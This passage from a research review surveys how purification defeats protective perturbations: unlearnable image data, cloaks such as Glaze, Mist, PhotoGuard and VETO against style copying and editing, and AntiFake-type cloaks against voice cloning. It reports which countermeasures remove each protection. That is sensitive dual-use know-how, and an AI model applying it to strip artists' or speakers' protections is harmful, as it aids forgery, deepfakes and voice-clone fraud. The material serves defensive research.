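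Results are also less uniform on larger images. On 100 ImageNet categories, where a classifier trained on clean data scores 80.1%, AVATAR raised accuracy from 1.8% to 72.8% against error-minimising noise but only from 13.3% to 39.8% against the robust version of that noise. Yu and colleagues reached 72.6% against the robust version with their autoencoder, on a similar subset.

### Why limiting information removes the pattern

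Yu and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in the compressed list, and the actual value is a random draw. They train it to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ · max(K, K₀)

Here x is the protected picture and x̂ is the rebuilt one. K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's numbers and standard random noise, and λ is a weight. If K were zero, the numbers would contain no information about the picture, so K limits how much information gets through. The target K₀ sets how tight the limit is, because lowering K below K₀ brings no further reward.

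The limit affects the pattern because of what makes the pattern useful to its owner. A good false cue separates the classes cleanly: its values lie far apart for different classes and close together within each class. For a single feature and two classes, let r be half the distance between the class averages, divided by the spread within a class. Yu and colleagues prove that, after rescaling to a standard mean and variance, the cost K of passing this feature on intact satisfies

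½ ln(1 + r²) − ln 2 ≤ K ≤ ½ ln(1 + r²)

A weak cue with r = 0.5 requires at most 0.11, while a very clean one with r = 10 requires at least 1.6. When the limit is tight, the encoder has to blur the features that require the most, and the cue becomes less informative about the label.

This cannot be the whole explanation, because real features that separate dogs from ships also have a high r, and the theorem does not explain why the autoencoder would keep them. The pattern's faintness probably also contributes, since omitting it adds little to the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², whereas omitting the dog would add a lot. The experiments are consistent with both explanations. As Yu and colleagues tightened the limit, accuracy first rose as the pattern disappeared, then fell as useful content was lost too. At equal PSNR, classifiers trained on the autoencoder's pictures also did better than those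 trained on JPEGs.

The full method also tries to isolate the pattern. Most patterns vary little within a class, so a short code for each class can describe much of them. Yu and colleagues add a second decoder, which receives this code and the picture's compressed numbers and learns to predict what the first decoder left out, x − x̂. They subtract the predicted pattern, then pass the picture through a newly trained autoencoder with a looser limit, which keeps more detail.

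Without the first round's subtraction, accuracy against error-minimising noise was 91.9%, about the same as with the full method. But accuracy fell from 91.2% to 66.8% against LSP, and from 89.0% to 51.7% against the one-pixel shortcut. Limiting information was therefore enough to counter the faint noise, but not LSP's coloured blocks or a single extreme pixel.

### Does the collector need clean data?

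The usual objection to diffusion purifiers is that someone has to train them on clean pictures like the protected ones, and a collector who had such pictures might not need the protected ones. This objection applies to AVATAR's main experiments, because the diffusion model for CIFAR-10 was trained on the same 50,000 pictures that the owner was supposed to be protecting.

Dolatabadi and colleagues checked whether this explained their results. They split the data so that the purifier and the owner used different pictures, and found that the overlap made no difference. They then replaced the purifier with a publicly available model trained on small ImageNet pictures. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.2% against error-minimising noise, 89.0% against TAP and 83.0% against LSP, a loss of no more than three points. On SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, the ImageNet model did slightly better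 than the matched one against most protections.

They also ran a small face-recognition test with a diffusion model trained on a different collection of faces. The model restored recognition of the protected people for every protection except LSP, which had left visible patches on the photographs.

Jiang and colleagues avoided the owner's training pictures, but by default they trained the purifier on the unlabelled CIFAR-10 test pictures, on which they later scored the classifier. This could have inflated the results. Their test with mismatched data suggests that any such effect was small. A purifier trained on CIFAR-100 still restored accuracy to 92.1% against error-minimising noise and 89.1% against LSP. One trained only on house numbers restored it to 89.3% and 85.6%, although its pictures were blurrier. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the steering compensates for the mismatch. The mismatch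 reduced accuracy more on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. Against error-minimising noise, the house-number purifier restored accuracy there to only 52.9%, compared with 66.9% for one trained on CIFAR-10.

In an extreme case, Dolatabadi and colleagues trained a diffusion model only on TAP-protected CIFAR-10 images, then used it to purify data protected by seven methods, including TAP. Purification restored accuracy to between 60% and 76% for the other six, but only to 35.1% for TAP. This supports the usual explanation of why purification works, since a model trained on TAP's perturbations would be expected to reproduce them. An owner could exploit this only by protecting nearly all the data purifiers learn from.

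Yu and colleagues train their autoencoder on the protected set and use no outside pictures, so the objection doesn't apply to it. It needs the labels, though, and enough protected pictures to learn the pattern. In a related experiment, 1% of CIFAR-10 was enough for the autoencoder to learn to generate patterns that made the other 99% unlearnable too. Unusual data may therefore be safer from an off-the-shelf diffusion model, but not necessarily from this method.

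### Designs meant to last

Dolatabadi and colleagues go as far as to say that imperceptible changes cannot protect data. They support this with a theorem about the amount of noise s that AVATAR should add to a picture with d values. In slightly simplified notation, s must satisfy

2 · log((2‖δ‖² + 4d) / M) ≤ s ≤ M / 4d

for some positive number M, and the expected squared distance between the purified and the clean picture is then at most 2M + 2Δ, where Δ is another positive quantity. A stronger perturbation δ requires more noise, and too much noise destroys the content. The direction of the argument is reasonable, but the bound is too loose to prove anything. No value of s meets both conditions unless M is at least about 2.8d, which puts the permitted distance above 5.6d. Two pictures with values between −1 and 1 can never be more than 4d apart. The case against unlearnable data is therefore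 experimental, and a better design could in principle survive.

Some recent designs come with formal guarantees. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, train a surrogate classifier on the protected data and call its weights θ̂. They then certify an accuracy h for which

Pr[A(θ̂ + v + ε) ≤ h] ≥ q, for every shift v of length at most η

where A is accuracy on clean pictures and ε is random noise added to the weights. On CIFAR-10, with q = 0.9 and η = 1, they certified about 14%. But this guarantee covers randomly disturbed copies of one classifier, whereas a collector searches for weights that work well. Adversarial training on the certified data gave 85.0% accuracy, the same as on clean data. Fine-tuning on a fifth of the clean training set also raised an ordinary classifier from 11.6% to 72.4%. Neither result contradicts the certificate, which doesn't cover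 such classifiers. Nor does it cover a collector who purifies the pictures first and trains a different classifier on them.

*Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) addresses another weakness of existing protections, which do little when protected data is mixed with clean data, as it usually is when collectors combine many sources. A classifier trained on a clean half of CIFAR-10 scored 91.2%. Adding a half protected by an earlier method raised the score to 92.5%, while adding one protected by the new method lowered it to 69.7%.

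Their method increases the Bayes error, the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier would make:

E[1 − max_c p(c | x)]

where p(c | x) is the probability that picture x belongs to class c. If the pictures really were that ambiguous, no purifier could recover the labels from them alone. What Zhang and colleagues prove, however, is that an estimate of this error rises, and they calculate the estimate from the similarity between pictures in the sample. If people can still recognise the pictures, the true ambiguity cannot have grown much. A purifier that moves the pictures back towards natural ones might then undo the effect, and the proof doesn't exclude it.

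Designers of unlearnable data are aware of purification. *DiffUE* (2026), which uses a diffusion autoencoder to make data unlearnable, discusses both AVATAR and the method of Jiang and colleagues as countermeasures. It also describes extensions of unlearnable data to music and video. *Latent Diffusion Unlearning* (2025) gives the most direct report of a protection that survives purification. It makes its changes in latent space and reports resistance to DiffPure across runs of 10 to 250 steps. This is evidence about only one purifier, and robust error-minimising noise shows that a design can withstand one countermeasure and fail against the next. Unlike the other protections here, this one is meant to stop people from teaching an image generator a particular subject from a few pictures.

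## Cloaks against style copying and image editing

Anyone who has a few pictures by an artist can teach an image generator that artist's style. The most effective way is fine-tuning, in which a forger takes a finished model such as Stable Diffusion and trains it a little further on the artist's work. The model can then draw a castle or a shoe in that style, even if it had never seen the style before fine-tuning. The threat to photographs is more direct, because an image-editing model can change a person's clothes or move them into a new scene without any training on their pictures.

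The cloaks Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are meant to disrupt fine-tuning, and PhotoGuard is meant to disrupt editing. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) report over a million downloads of such tools.

### What each cloak attacks

A cloak can attack Stable Diffusion's encoder, its denoiser, or the whole process from input to finished picture.

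Glaze attacks the encoder. It picks a different style from a list of 50, choosing one that is moderately far from the artist's own, and uses an image model to redraw each artwork in that style. Then it looks for a faint change δ that makes the encoder give the original artwork nearly the same numbers as the redrawn one. Hönig and colleagues write the goal as

minimise ‖E(x + δ) − E(xₛ)‖² + α · max(V(x + δ, x) − p, 0)

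where E is the encoder, x the artwork and xₛ the redrawn version. V is a perceptual measure of the difference between two pictures, p is the difference that the user will accept, and α sets the penalty for going beyond it. People looking at a cloaked Munch still see a Munch, but a model that trains on it receives numbers that might describe a Van Gogh.

Mist also attacks the encoder, but it pulls every picture towards the same unrelated target image and limits how much each pixel value can change. It has a second mode that attacks the denoiser.

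Anti-DreamBooth attacks the denoiser. Its name comes from DreamBooth, a fine-tuning method for teaching a model a particular person or object. The cloak tries to make the denoiser's errors on the protected pictures as large as possible, on the assumption that a model that reconstructs pictures badly will also copy them badly. Fine-tuning reduces exactly these errors, so the cloak has to work on a model that has already trained on the cloaked pictures:

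choose δ to maximise min_θ E‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t)‖²

Here zₜ is the compressed cloaked picture with noise ε added up to level t, and ε_θ is the denoiser's estimate of that noise. This problem has the same two levels as the one that owners of unlearnable data face. Anti-DreamBooth approximates a solution by alternating a few steps of fine-tuning a surrogate model with a few steps of improving the cloak.

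PhotoGuard has two versions. Its encoder attack changes the picture so that its compressed form moves closer to that of a plain grey image, which leaves the editor little to work from. Its diffusion attack computes the cloak through the entire editing process, which takes far more memory. In *VETO*, Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) consider the diffusion attack impractical for the much larger editors now in use. Most studies since PhotoGuard, including theirs, test the encoder attack.

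### Copies of ten artists

Hönig and colleagues tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth on the work of ten artists. Five were historical, including Munch, Hopper and Dürer, and five were contemporary artists with little presence in the model's training data. They cloaked 18 pictures by each artist, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them and used the model to generate pictures of ten subjects. Five paid online workers then compared each result with a picture from a model fine-tuned on the same artist's unprotected work. The workers chose which picture was of higher quality and which better fitted the artist's style.

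A perfect cloak would give a preference rate near 0%, because the judges would always choose the copy made from unprotected art. A rate of 50% means they could not tell the difference.

The researchers tried four countermeasures: adding random noise to the cloaked pictures, applying DiffPure, adding noise and then using an upscaler, and applying IMPRESS++. IMPRESS++ is a more complicated method based on IMPRESS, the first purifier designed against style cloaks. The autoencoder tends to change how a cloaked picture looks, and IMPRESS adjusts the picture until the input and output match. The table shows how often judges preferred the copy made from cloaked art, first for quality and then for style.

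| Countermeasure | Glaze | Mist | Anti-DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.2% / 30.8% | 9.0% / 19.4% | 11.6% / 21.8% |
| Random noise | 29.6% / 35.4% | 21.0% / 35.4% | 20.6% / 31.2% |
| DiffPure | 32.0% / 37.6% | 35.8% / 37.4% | 26.6% / 31.0% |
| IMPRESS++ | 35.4% / 27.8% | 37.4% / 31.6% | 32.2% / 28.6% |
| Noise, then upscaling | 39.4% / 41.6% | 42.8% / 44.2% | 45.0% / 44.0% |
| Best of the four | 56.6% / 51.2% | 62.0% / 53.4% | 56.6% / 52.4% |

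Noise followed by upscaling worked best against all three tools, and the more complicated IMPRESS++ did not improve on it. The rates are still a little below 50%. Each is based on 500 votes, so most of the shortfall is probably real, with a small part of the protection or some damage from the purifier remaining. The last row describes a forger who tries all four countermeasures and keeps the best result each time. A real forger would do this, but the comparison is somewhat generous to the forger because the model trained on unprotected art got only one attempt.

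Glaze did poorly even when nobody tried to remove it. By this measure, the Glaze team's own study implied a rate of at most 10%. Hönig and colleagues traced the gap to the software used for fine-tuning. The script that the Glaze team sent them used Stable Diffusion 1.5, although the Glaze paper names version 2.1. That script made worse copies even from unprotected art. Artists can't control which script a forger uses, so a cloak that works against only one script isn't much help.

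The averages also combine very different results for individual artists. On Glaze-protected images, noise and upscaling reached 56% on quality for Hopper but only 12% for one of the contemporary artists. The model also copied that artist badly from unprotected pictures, so the cloak may have contributed little to the low score. Artists cannot check in advance how well a cloak will protect their own work.

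The judges were lay people. Hönig and colleagues had hoped to recruit artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to take part in a study of the tools' weaknesses. A few artists agreed that the copies of their own work were successful, but too few for a statistical result. The researchers argue that lay opinion still matters because lay people buy art. This is a good reason to think artists could lose customers, but a weaker reason to think the model has captured their style, since another illustrator might notice differences in line or composition that a casual viewer would miss.

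Inattentive judges could also distort the results, because random clicking pushes the rate towards 50%, which this study counts as a successful copy. In a pilot, the answers were barely better than chance, and the researchers then added checks to screen out careless workers. The checks seem to have worked, at least for quality. With no countermeasure, judges preferred the copies from Mist-protected art only 9% of the time, so they could evidently see the damage. The style rates in the same row are all about ten points closer to 50%, which could mean that the cloaks spoil quality more than style, or just that lay judges find style harder to assess.

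### Why the noise has to come first

The developers of Glaze and Mist both claimed that their cloaks withstood upscaling. Hönig and colleagues agree that upscaling alone leaves the cloak more or less intact. An upscaler has to preserve what is in the small picture it receives. If that picture looks clean, the upscaler treats its faint patterns as detail and enlarges them with everything else. The Glaze team had also tested JPEG compression followed by upscaling, but compression leaves small artefacts, which the upscaler magnified.

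Adding noise changes how the upscaler treats fine detail. The upscaler in this study was trained on pictures with added noise and takes the amount of noise as an input. Given a noisy picture, it discards fine detail that could be noise and generates new detail in its place. This also removes most of the cloak, which is mixed in with the noise. Noise without the upscaler only covers the cloak with grain, which explains the modest rates in the second row of the table.

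This is close to the reasoning behind DiffPure and fits the results. But Hönig and colleagues support it with sample pictures and did not measure how much of the cloak remained at each stage.

### The Glaze team's side

The Glaze team had already replied to IMPRESS in 2023, objecting that the evaluation relied on automated scores, which it considers unreliable for judging style, and that purification had little effect for artists who were not well represented in the model's training data. The second objection matters because a model trained on thousands of Van Goghs can imitate him from his name alone, so a test on Van Gogh is weak evidence about a living illustrator.

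Hönig and colleagues designed their study with both objections in mind. They used human judges and found that noise and upscaling worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%). Later evidence on IMPRESS partly supports the Glaze team. In *Purify Once, Edit Freely*, Zhao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested it against six cloaks that protect pictures from editing. For five of them, the edits were further from the intended result than with no purifier.

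After the user study, the Glaze team released version 2.0, which it said was much more robust against the newest models. Hönig and colleagues tested it on the work of one contemporary cartoon-style artist, the style for which the team had promised the largest improvement. The new cloak was more visible, yet noise and upscaling still allowed almost perfect copies. A new version of Mist gave the same result. These results are weaker evidence than the main study because the researchers judged them by eye and tested only one artist.

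Hönig and colleagues also sent their findings to the Glaze team before publication, and the team responded with version 2.1. Hönig and colleagues accept that this version protects against the specific methods they had described, but they object that artworks already online keep their old cloaks and that a forger could adapt to the new version as well. None of the later tests described below includes Glaze, so they do not settle the matter. Glaze is harder to study than the other cloaks because its code is not public, and the team declined to share it with Hönig and colleagues.

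### Edits with a model the cloak was not made for

Zhao and colleagues studied six cloaks against editing: PhotoGuard, Mist, AdvDM, SDS, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint. They computed all six against the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 1.5, which redraws a chosen part of a picture to fit a written instruction, and allowed a budget of 16/255. They ran 2,100 editing tasks on portraits, animals and objects.

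To measure how much the cloak disrupted editing, they edited the original and the cloaked picture in the same way, with the same random seed, and calculated the PSNR between the two results. A higher value means less disruption. The values are low throughout because even a small change to the input can make the editor produce a very different picture.

The table compares four purifiers. GrIDPure is a version of DiffPure that cleans a picture in overlapping patches. Zhao and colleagues made the last two by retraining public models on ordinary pictures with random noise, without any cloaked pictures. One is a retrained copy of Stable Diffusion's encoder, and the other, EditorClean, is a much larger image model with a different architecture. The bottom row shows what each purifier does to uncloaked pictures.

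| Cloak | No purifier | JPEG | GrIDPure | Retrained encoder | EditorClean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 15.7 | 16.3 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.5 |
| AdvPaint | 13.8 | 16.9 | 16.5 | 17.3 | 19.4 |
| DiffusionGuard | 15.2 | 18.4 | 16.6 | 17.7 | 19.3 |
| Mist | 14.6 | 16.3 | 16.1 | 16.8 | 17.9 |
| PhotoGuard | 14.7 | 16.4 | 16.1 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| SDS | 16.0 | 17.0 | 16.5 | 17.0 | 19.1 |
| No cloak | – | 22.2 | 16.6 | 17.6 | 19.6 |

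Zhao and colleagues summarise the gain from EditorClean as 3 to 6 decibels. In this table it ranges from 2.8 for AdvDM to 5.5 for AdvPaint. For three of the cloaks, the result is within half a decibel of what EditorClean achieves on uncloaked pictures, so hardly any protection was left. Mist and PhotoGuard retained more protection.

These strong cloaks visibly distorted the pictures. At half the perturbation budget, which is closer to what an owner would accept, EditorClean reached between 19.4 and 19.7 decibels against all six. JPEG compression alone was enough against some of them, reaching 20.3 decibels against DiffusionGuard, compared with 19.4 for EditorClean.

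Zhao and colleagues also tested style copying, using works by three artists. Software that classifies paintings by genre identified the correct genre for 99.7% of copies made from unprotected art and 0.7% of those made from Mist-protected art. Treating the protected art with EditorClean raised the figure to 99.3%, while JPEG compression raised it to 90.3%. The Glaze team's objection to automated scores applies here too, but the scoring alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

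### Does an unfamiliar model act as a purifier?

Zhao and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from these results. They argue that an image generator the cloak doesn't affect still redraws the picture and removes the cloak in the process, whereas when a perturbation computed against one classifier fails to fool another, the failure has no other effect. Any editor sufficiently unlike the defender's surrogate would then be a purifier, even for a user who has never heard of cloaks. Any other software can then edit the purified picture freely.

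Their most direct evidence comes from five current editors, including ChatGPT-4o, Gemini Pro and Qwen-Image. The researchers gave them pictures with cloaks made for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and report that all five carried out the requested edits, such as moving a kitten onto an indoor table, about as well as on clean pictures. They support this with example pictures but no measurements. The examples show only that the cloaks failed to disturb these editors. To show that the editors had removed the cloaks, the researchers would have had to pass the edited pictures back to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and check whether it could edit them normally.

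By contrast, with no purifier, the cloaks still worked against Stable Diffusion 2.0, although they were not made for that model either. The edits were about as poor as on version 1.5, and for four of the six cloaks they were slightly further from the clean result. A plausible reason is that the two versions are closely related. Hönig and colleagues note that versions 1.5 and 2.1 use the same encoder. If 2.0 does too, a cloak that attacks the encoder would have the same target in 1.5 and 2.0.

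Zhao and colleagues also tested Step1X-Edit, a newer editor built as a transformer (an architecture explained below). They recomputed the PhotoGuard, AdvDM and Mist cloaks to target it, then purified the pictures with EditorClean, a different transformer. PSNR rose from 17.7–20.1 decibels to 22.6–23.0. They conclude that two models of the same type can differ enough for one to remove cloaks made for the other.

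These results don't separate the effect of using an unfamiliar model from the effect of training it to remove noise. EditorClean and the retrained encoder both had that training, and the encoder differs from the defender's surrogate only by a short period of extra training. Yet for every cloak in the table, the encoder comes within about a decibel of its score on uncloaked pictures, so a purifier doesn't need a different architecture. EditorClean's advantage over the others may come largely from its size and quality, since it also damages uncloaked pictures less than GrIDPure or the retrained encoder does.

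Pleimling and colleagues' test of UnGANable provides the best support for the broader claim. An ordinary copy of Stable Diffusion 3 removed the cloak well enough for the original deepfake software to work again, although UnGANable was easy to defeat.

### Cloaks meant to survive purification

Since 2025 several groups have designed cloaks to resist purifiers. One approach is to make the cloak look more like part of a natural picture. *BlurGuard* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) is based on the observation that natural pictures contain a lot of gradual variation and little very fine variation, in fairly regular proportions. Ordinary cloaks add too much fine variation. People don't notice the excess, but software can easily detect it by sorting the picture by frequency, and a purifier can remove it.

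BlurGuard therefore blurs the cloak before adding it. The amount of blur differs between regions of the picture, so that a textured area can carry finer changes than a smooth one. To choose the amounts, the method minimises

max_b |log(P_b(x̂) / P_b(x))|

where P_b is the average strength of the variation in frequency band b, x is the original and x̂ the cloaked picture. The value is zero if the cloak leaves the proportions unchanged in every band. The cloak itself uses PhotoGuard's encoder attack.

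Kim and colleagues tested the BlurGuard cloak on 80 photographs against seven purifiers, including DiffPure, GrIDPure, IMPRESS and noise followed by upscaling. For each photograph, they counted only the purifier that weakened the cloak most, as if the attacker always knew which one to pick. They used a statistic called FID to measure how far edits of the cloaked pictures differed, as a set, from edits of the originals. On this measure, they report that BlurGuard kept 92.9% of its effect, while four older cloaks kept between 38.5% and 48.4%.

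The percentages make the difference look larger than it is, because BlurGuard was much weaker before purification. Its FID score fell from 116 to 108, while the older cloaks started between 189 and 256 and ended between 91 and 98. After purification, BlurGuard was about ten points ahead of the best of them. Applying the same blurring to Mist was more impressive, raising Mist's score after purification from 91 to 138. FID also doesn't show whether an edit succeeded, because an edit can differ a good deal from the one the attacker would have got from the unprotected original and still be good enough to use.

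Work on classifiers supports the idea, since gradual changes in brightness and colour also survived DiffPure there. The evidence on unfamiliar models is weaker. Kim and colleagues computed cloaks against Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested them on version 2.1, where BlurGuard scored 153 and the best older cloak scored 151. If the two versions also share an encoder, this was not a hard test for a cloak that attacks the encoder.

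DCT-Shield uses a related idea to resist compression. According to the survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026), it makes its changes in the frequency components that JPEG uses, so that more of the cloak survives when someone saves the image as a JPEG.

AntiPure takes the opposite approach and attacks the purifier. In *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification*, Yang, Cao and colleagues (2025) first explain why this is difficult. Much of the power of cloaks against Stable Diffusion comes from misleading its encoder, which is easy to do. When they bypassed the encoder and perturbed the compressed version of the image directly, the cloak did far less damage to fine-tuning. Purifiers such as DiffPure and GrIDPure work on pixels and have no encoder. They also don't train on the cloaked picture,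 so the cloak can't corrupt their training. And because they add only a little noise, the picture's overall structure is already fixed when they start, leaving only the fine detail open to attack.

AntiPure works within that limit. It searches for a change to the picture that makes the purifier produce too much fine texture in each small patch. It also tries to make the purifier's noise estimate for the correct stage of the process resemble its estimate for a much earlier stage, so that the purifier miscalculates how much noise is left.

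Yang and colleagues tested AntiPure on photographs of 100 people. They purified the photographs with GrIDPure, fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on them and used face-recognition software to compare the generated faces with the real ones. On one collection of faces, the similarity was 0.55 with AntiPure and between 0.59 and 0.61 with four older cloaks. On the other, it was 0.61 with AntiPure, 0.64 to 0.67 with the older cloaks and 0.69 without any cloak or purifier. So the generated person was still recognisable. AntiPure also left speckles and odd patches of texture on the generated faces, which Yang and colleagues consider enough for people to tell that the picture is fake. This is a much smaller benefit than preventing the fake, and a forger might be able to clean up the finished pictures, as one of the countermeasures in the study by Hönig and colleagues did.

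AntiPure's effect grew as the researchers repeated the purification, presumably because each pass added more false texture. Anti-DreamBooth's effect shrank, and the two were about level after the longest purification. But after a short purification, Anti-DreamBooth disrupted the results more than twice as much by FID. An owner who chooses AntiPure is therefore relying on the forger to purify thoroughly, with a purifier like the one the owner expected.

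The second part of that bet is untested. The owner needs full access to the purifier to compute the cloak, and Yang and colleagues did not try a different purifier. They changed only the model they fine-tuned afterwards, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to 1.5, and they leave transfer to unknown models for future work. The experiment by Wesego and Rooshenas is discouraging, because changes made for one purifier mostly failed against another.

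### Cloaks for current editors

Many current editors are transformers. They divide the picture into small patches and build the new picture, also in patches, on a canvas that starts as noise. At every layer, each patch of the canvas draws information from the written instruction, from the rest of the canvas and from the source picture. The shares, known as attention, always add up to one:

a_text + a_canvas + a_source = 1

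DeContext (2025), an early cloak for these editors, reduces a_source so that the editor makes less use of the protected picture. In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue that this is a mistake, because reducing the source's share increases that of the instruction and the canvas, and the editor can still draw what the attacker asked for. They tested this by changing the shares inside the editor FLUX.1 Kontext. With a_source set to zero, the editor still produced plausible pictures that followed the instruction. When they set it to one in the first few layers, the editor stopped editing and reproduced the source, even if the source was a plain black square.

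The cloak therefore pushes a_source as high as it can in those early layers, so that the editor copies the picture instead of editing it. At a budget of 12/255, it reduced the share of successful edits from 81.4% to 24.0%, averaged over two editors and two sets of pictures, compared with 43.0% for DeContext. Another AI model judged whether each edit had succeeded. For full-body photographs, only 5.1% of edits succeeded in FLUX.1 Kontext, but 56.4% did in FIBO Edit, where an older method protected them better.

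VETO, the cloak that Grebe and colleagues propose, spreads the attention between source and canvas as evenly as possible in both directions. The editor still uses the source but can't pick out the relevant details. On FLUX.2, a newer and larger editor, VETO reduced successful edits from 81% to 3.3% with a budget of only 4/255, and human raters gave similar figures.

The two studies disagree about PhotoGuard, though both recomputed its encoder attack for the editors they tested. Abdel Magid and colleagues found it almost useless at 12/255, since about 80% of edits still succeeded in both of their editors. Grebe and colleagues found that the same budget cut successful edits to 12% on FLUX.2, although the cloak was about four times as visible as VETO by a standard perceptual measure. On FIBO Edit, they needed 32/255 for a moderate effect. Old cloaks can therefore still work on some new editors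 if the owner recomputes them, but this isn't guaranteed.

Grebe and colleagues also took cloaks computed for a compressed version of FLUX.2 and tested them on four related models: the full model, a faster variant, a variant adapted to a painter's style, and a smaller model. Between 1.3% and 6.0% of edits succeeded, compared with 67% to 77% without protection. This good transfer matters in practice because attackers often run such variants, but all of these models belong to one family. To protect pictures from FIBO Edit as well, the researchers computed a joint cloak against both editors. It reduced the success rates of edits to 1.7% and 7.7%, but this method requires the owner to know in advance which editors to include.

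Ordinary handling, such as cropping or JPEG compression, is a bigger problem and could weaken VETO substantially at the small budget. Grebe and colleagues recovered much of the loss by doubling the budget and computing the cloak over many randomly altered copies of the picture. Even then, after compression and resizing that roughly imitated how social media sites process uploads, edits succeeded 55% as often as on unprotected pictures. GrIDPure weakened the cloak even more. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test their own cloak against compression or purification.

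## Cloaks against voice cloning

Copying a voice can take only a few seconds of recorded speech and no training, while copying an artist's style usually takes a set of pictures and a training run. In *De-AntiFake*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2025) mention a call in which scammers posing as a company's finance chief got an employee to transfer $25 million. Researchers have developed cloaks for recordings too, and Fan and colleagues tested three of them against a cloner who purifies the recording first.

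### How a clone is made and how a cloak spoils it

A cloning system first uses a network called a speaker encoder to turn the short sample into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the voice and ideally stays much the same whatever the person says. Another part of the system works out the sounds of the new sentence, either from written text or from a recording of someone else saying it. A synthesiser then produces those sounds in the voice the embedding describes. Speaker verification, which some banks use to identify callers, also relies on embeddings. It accepts a caller whose embedding is similar enough to the customer's.

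AntiFake (2023) attacks the encoder, much as Glaze does for pictures. It picks another speaker whose voice is unlike the owner's and looks for a small change δ to the recording that achieves the following:

minimise D(g(x + δ), g(x_T))

where g is the speaker encoder, x the owner's recording, x_T a recording of the other speaker, and D the distance between the two embeddings. People still hear the owner, but the cloning system receives an embedding that describes someone else, and the clone sounds like a stranger. To cover more than one cloning system, AntiFake computes the change against four encoders at once. AttackVC (2021) is an earlier cloak of the same general kind, and VoiceGuard (2023) also uses a model of human hearing to make the noise less noticeable.

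These cloaks are often audible. *Silence-the-Mimic* (Xu, 2026) used software that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. AntiFake's recordings scored 2.30 in a test against the commercial cloning service ElevenLabs. Fan and colleagues cite an average of 3.45 for a standard collection of ordinary speech.

### Clones before and after purification

Fan and colleagues took five sentences from each of 25 speakers and cloned them with six systems, three that start from text and three that convert one voice into another. Of the 750 clones made from untouched recordings, 739 fooled at least one of two verification systems, ECAPA-TDNN and Resemblyzer. The researchers kept only those 739 cases, so a cloak with no effect would score close to 100% in the table below.

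The table shows the share of clones that ECAPA-TDNN and Resemblyzer, in that order, accepted as the real speaker. WaveGuard uses simple signal processing. The other three purifiers are diffusion models built to defend speech classifiers, such as software that recognises spoken commands. AudioPure applies DiffPure's noising and denoising to the sound wave.

| Purifier | AntiFake | AttackVC | VoiceGuard |
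|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2% / 16.4% | 10.8% / 10.8% | 3.6% / 3.9% |
| WaveGuard | 15.9% / 10.5% | 31.7% / 21.6% | 26.2% / 12.5% |
| DualPure | 3.7% / 1.1% | 11.8% / 8.6% | 11.3% / 11.5% |
| WavePurifier | 29.9% / 29.3% | 53.6% / 50.5% | 42.3% / 38.5% |
| AudioPure | 40.1% / 45.1% | 73.4% / 77.7% | 65.6% / 71.2% |

All three cloaks work well if nobody tries to remove them and the owner has guessed the cloning system. AntiFake's averages in the top row combine very different results. At most 6% of clones passed when made by the four systems whose encoders the cloak was prepared for, compared with between 33% and 46% for the other two, OpenVoice and SeedVC. AttackVC and VoiceGuard could not disrupt SeedVC at all, even when Fan and colleagues computed the cloaks for it, because SeedVC also takes information about the voice from outside the speaker encoder. The AttackVC and VoiceGuard columns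 therefore exclude SeedVC.

AudioPure undid much of the protection. Across the three cloaks, the verifiers accepted 59.7% and 64.6% of the clones made from its output. Twenty listeners, who judged 800 pairs of recordings in total, also found that purification made the clones sound more like the real speaker. The table does not rank the cloaks fairly, because Fan and colleagues adjusted the strength of AttackVC and VoiceGuard for each cloning system but ran AntiFake at its default settings.

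### Removing the cloak and keeping the voice

More than a third of the clones still failed after AudioPure. Fan and colleagues traced these failures to distortion from the purification itself rather than to leftover cloak. In their plot of the embeddings, purified recordings of different speakers had moved closer together, and each had moved away from its clean original. The purified recordings also sounded muffled.

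The noise trade-off that limits DiffPure is harsher here. Running enough diffusion steps to remove the cloak also erases the details that distinguish one speaker from another, and the model fills in more generic ones. Command recognition still works, since "stop" is the same word in a different voice, but voice cloning depends on those details.

DualPure is the extreme case. It works on a picture of the sound with 32 frequency bands, which is enough to tell commands apart, but cloning systems typically use 80 or more. Fewer clones of AntiFake-protected speakers passed after DualPure than without purification. This doesn't show that AntiFake survived, because DualPure probably ruined the voice.

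Removing a signal and keeping what the user values therefore need separate tests. To test removal, researchers can purify a cloaked and a clean copy of the same recording and check whether the results match. Fan and colleagues did this with a purifier of AudioPure's type, and the two sets of embeddings largely overlapped, much as Liu and Wei had found for pictures. To test preservation, researchers have to compare the purified clean copy with the untouched original, and the purifier did much worse on this test. A rating of how natural the clone sounds is a poor substitute for either test. Clones made from recordings purified with AudioPure scored 3.14 on the automatic five-point scale, not far below the 3.42 for clones from clean recordings, although many of them no longer matched the speaker.

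*Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation* (2026) found the same pattern in a different task, identifying the speaker in a disguised recording. Most purifiers weakened the protective noise but distorted the speech enough to make the attack less effective. Only DAP removed almost all of the protection, and only up to a certain strength of noise. According to *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026), DAP was the first diffusion purifier designed for speaker verification. That may be why it did better, since verification depends on details that a command recogniser can ignore.

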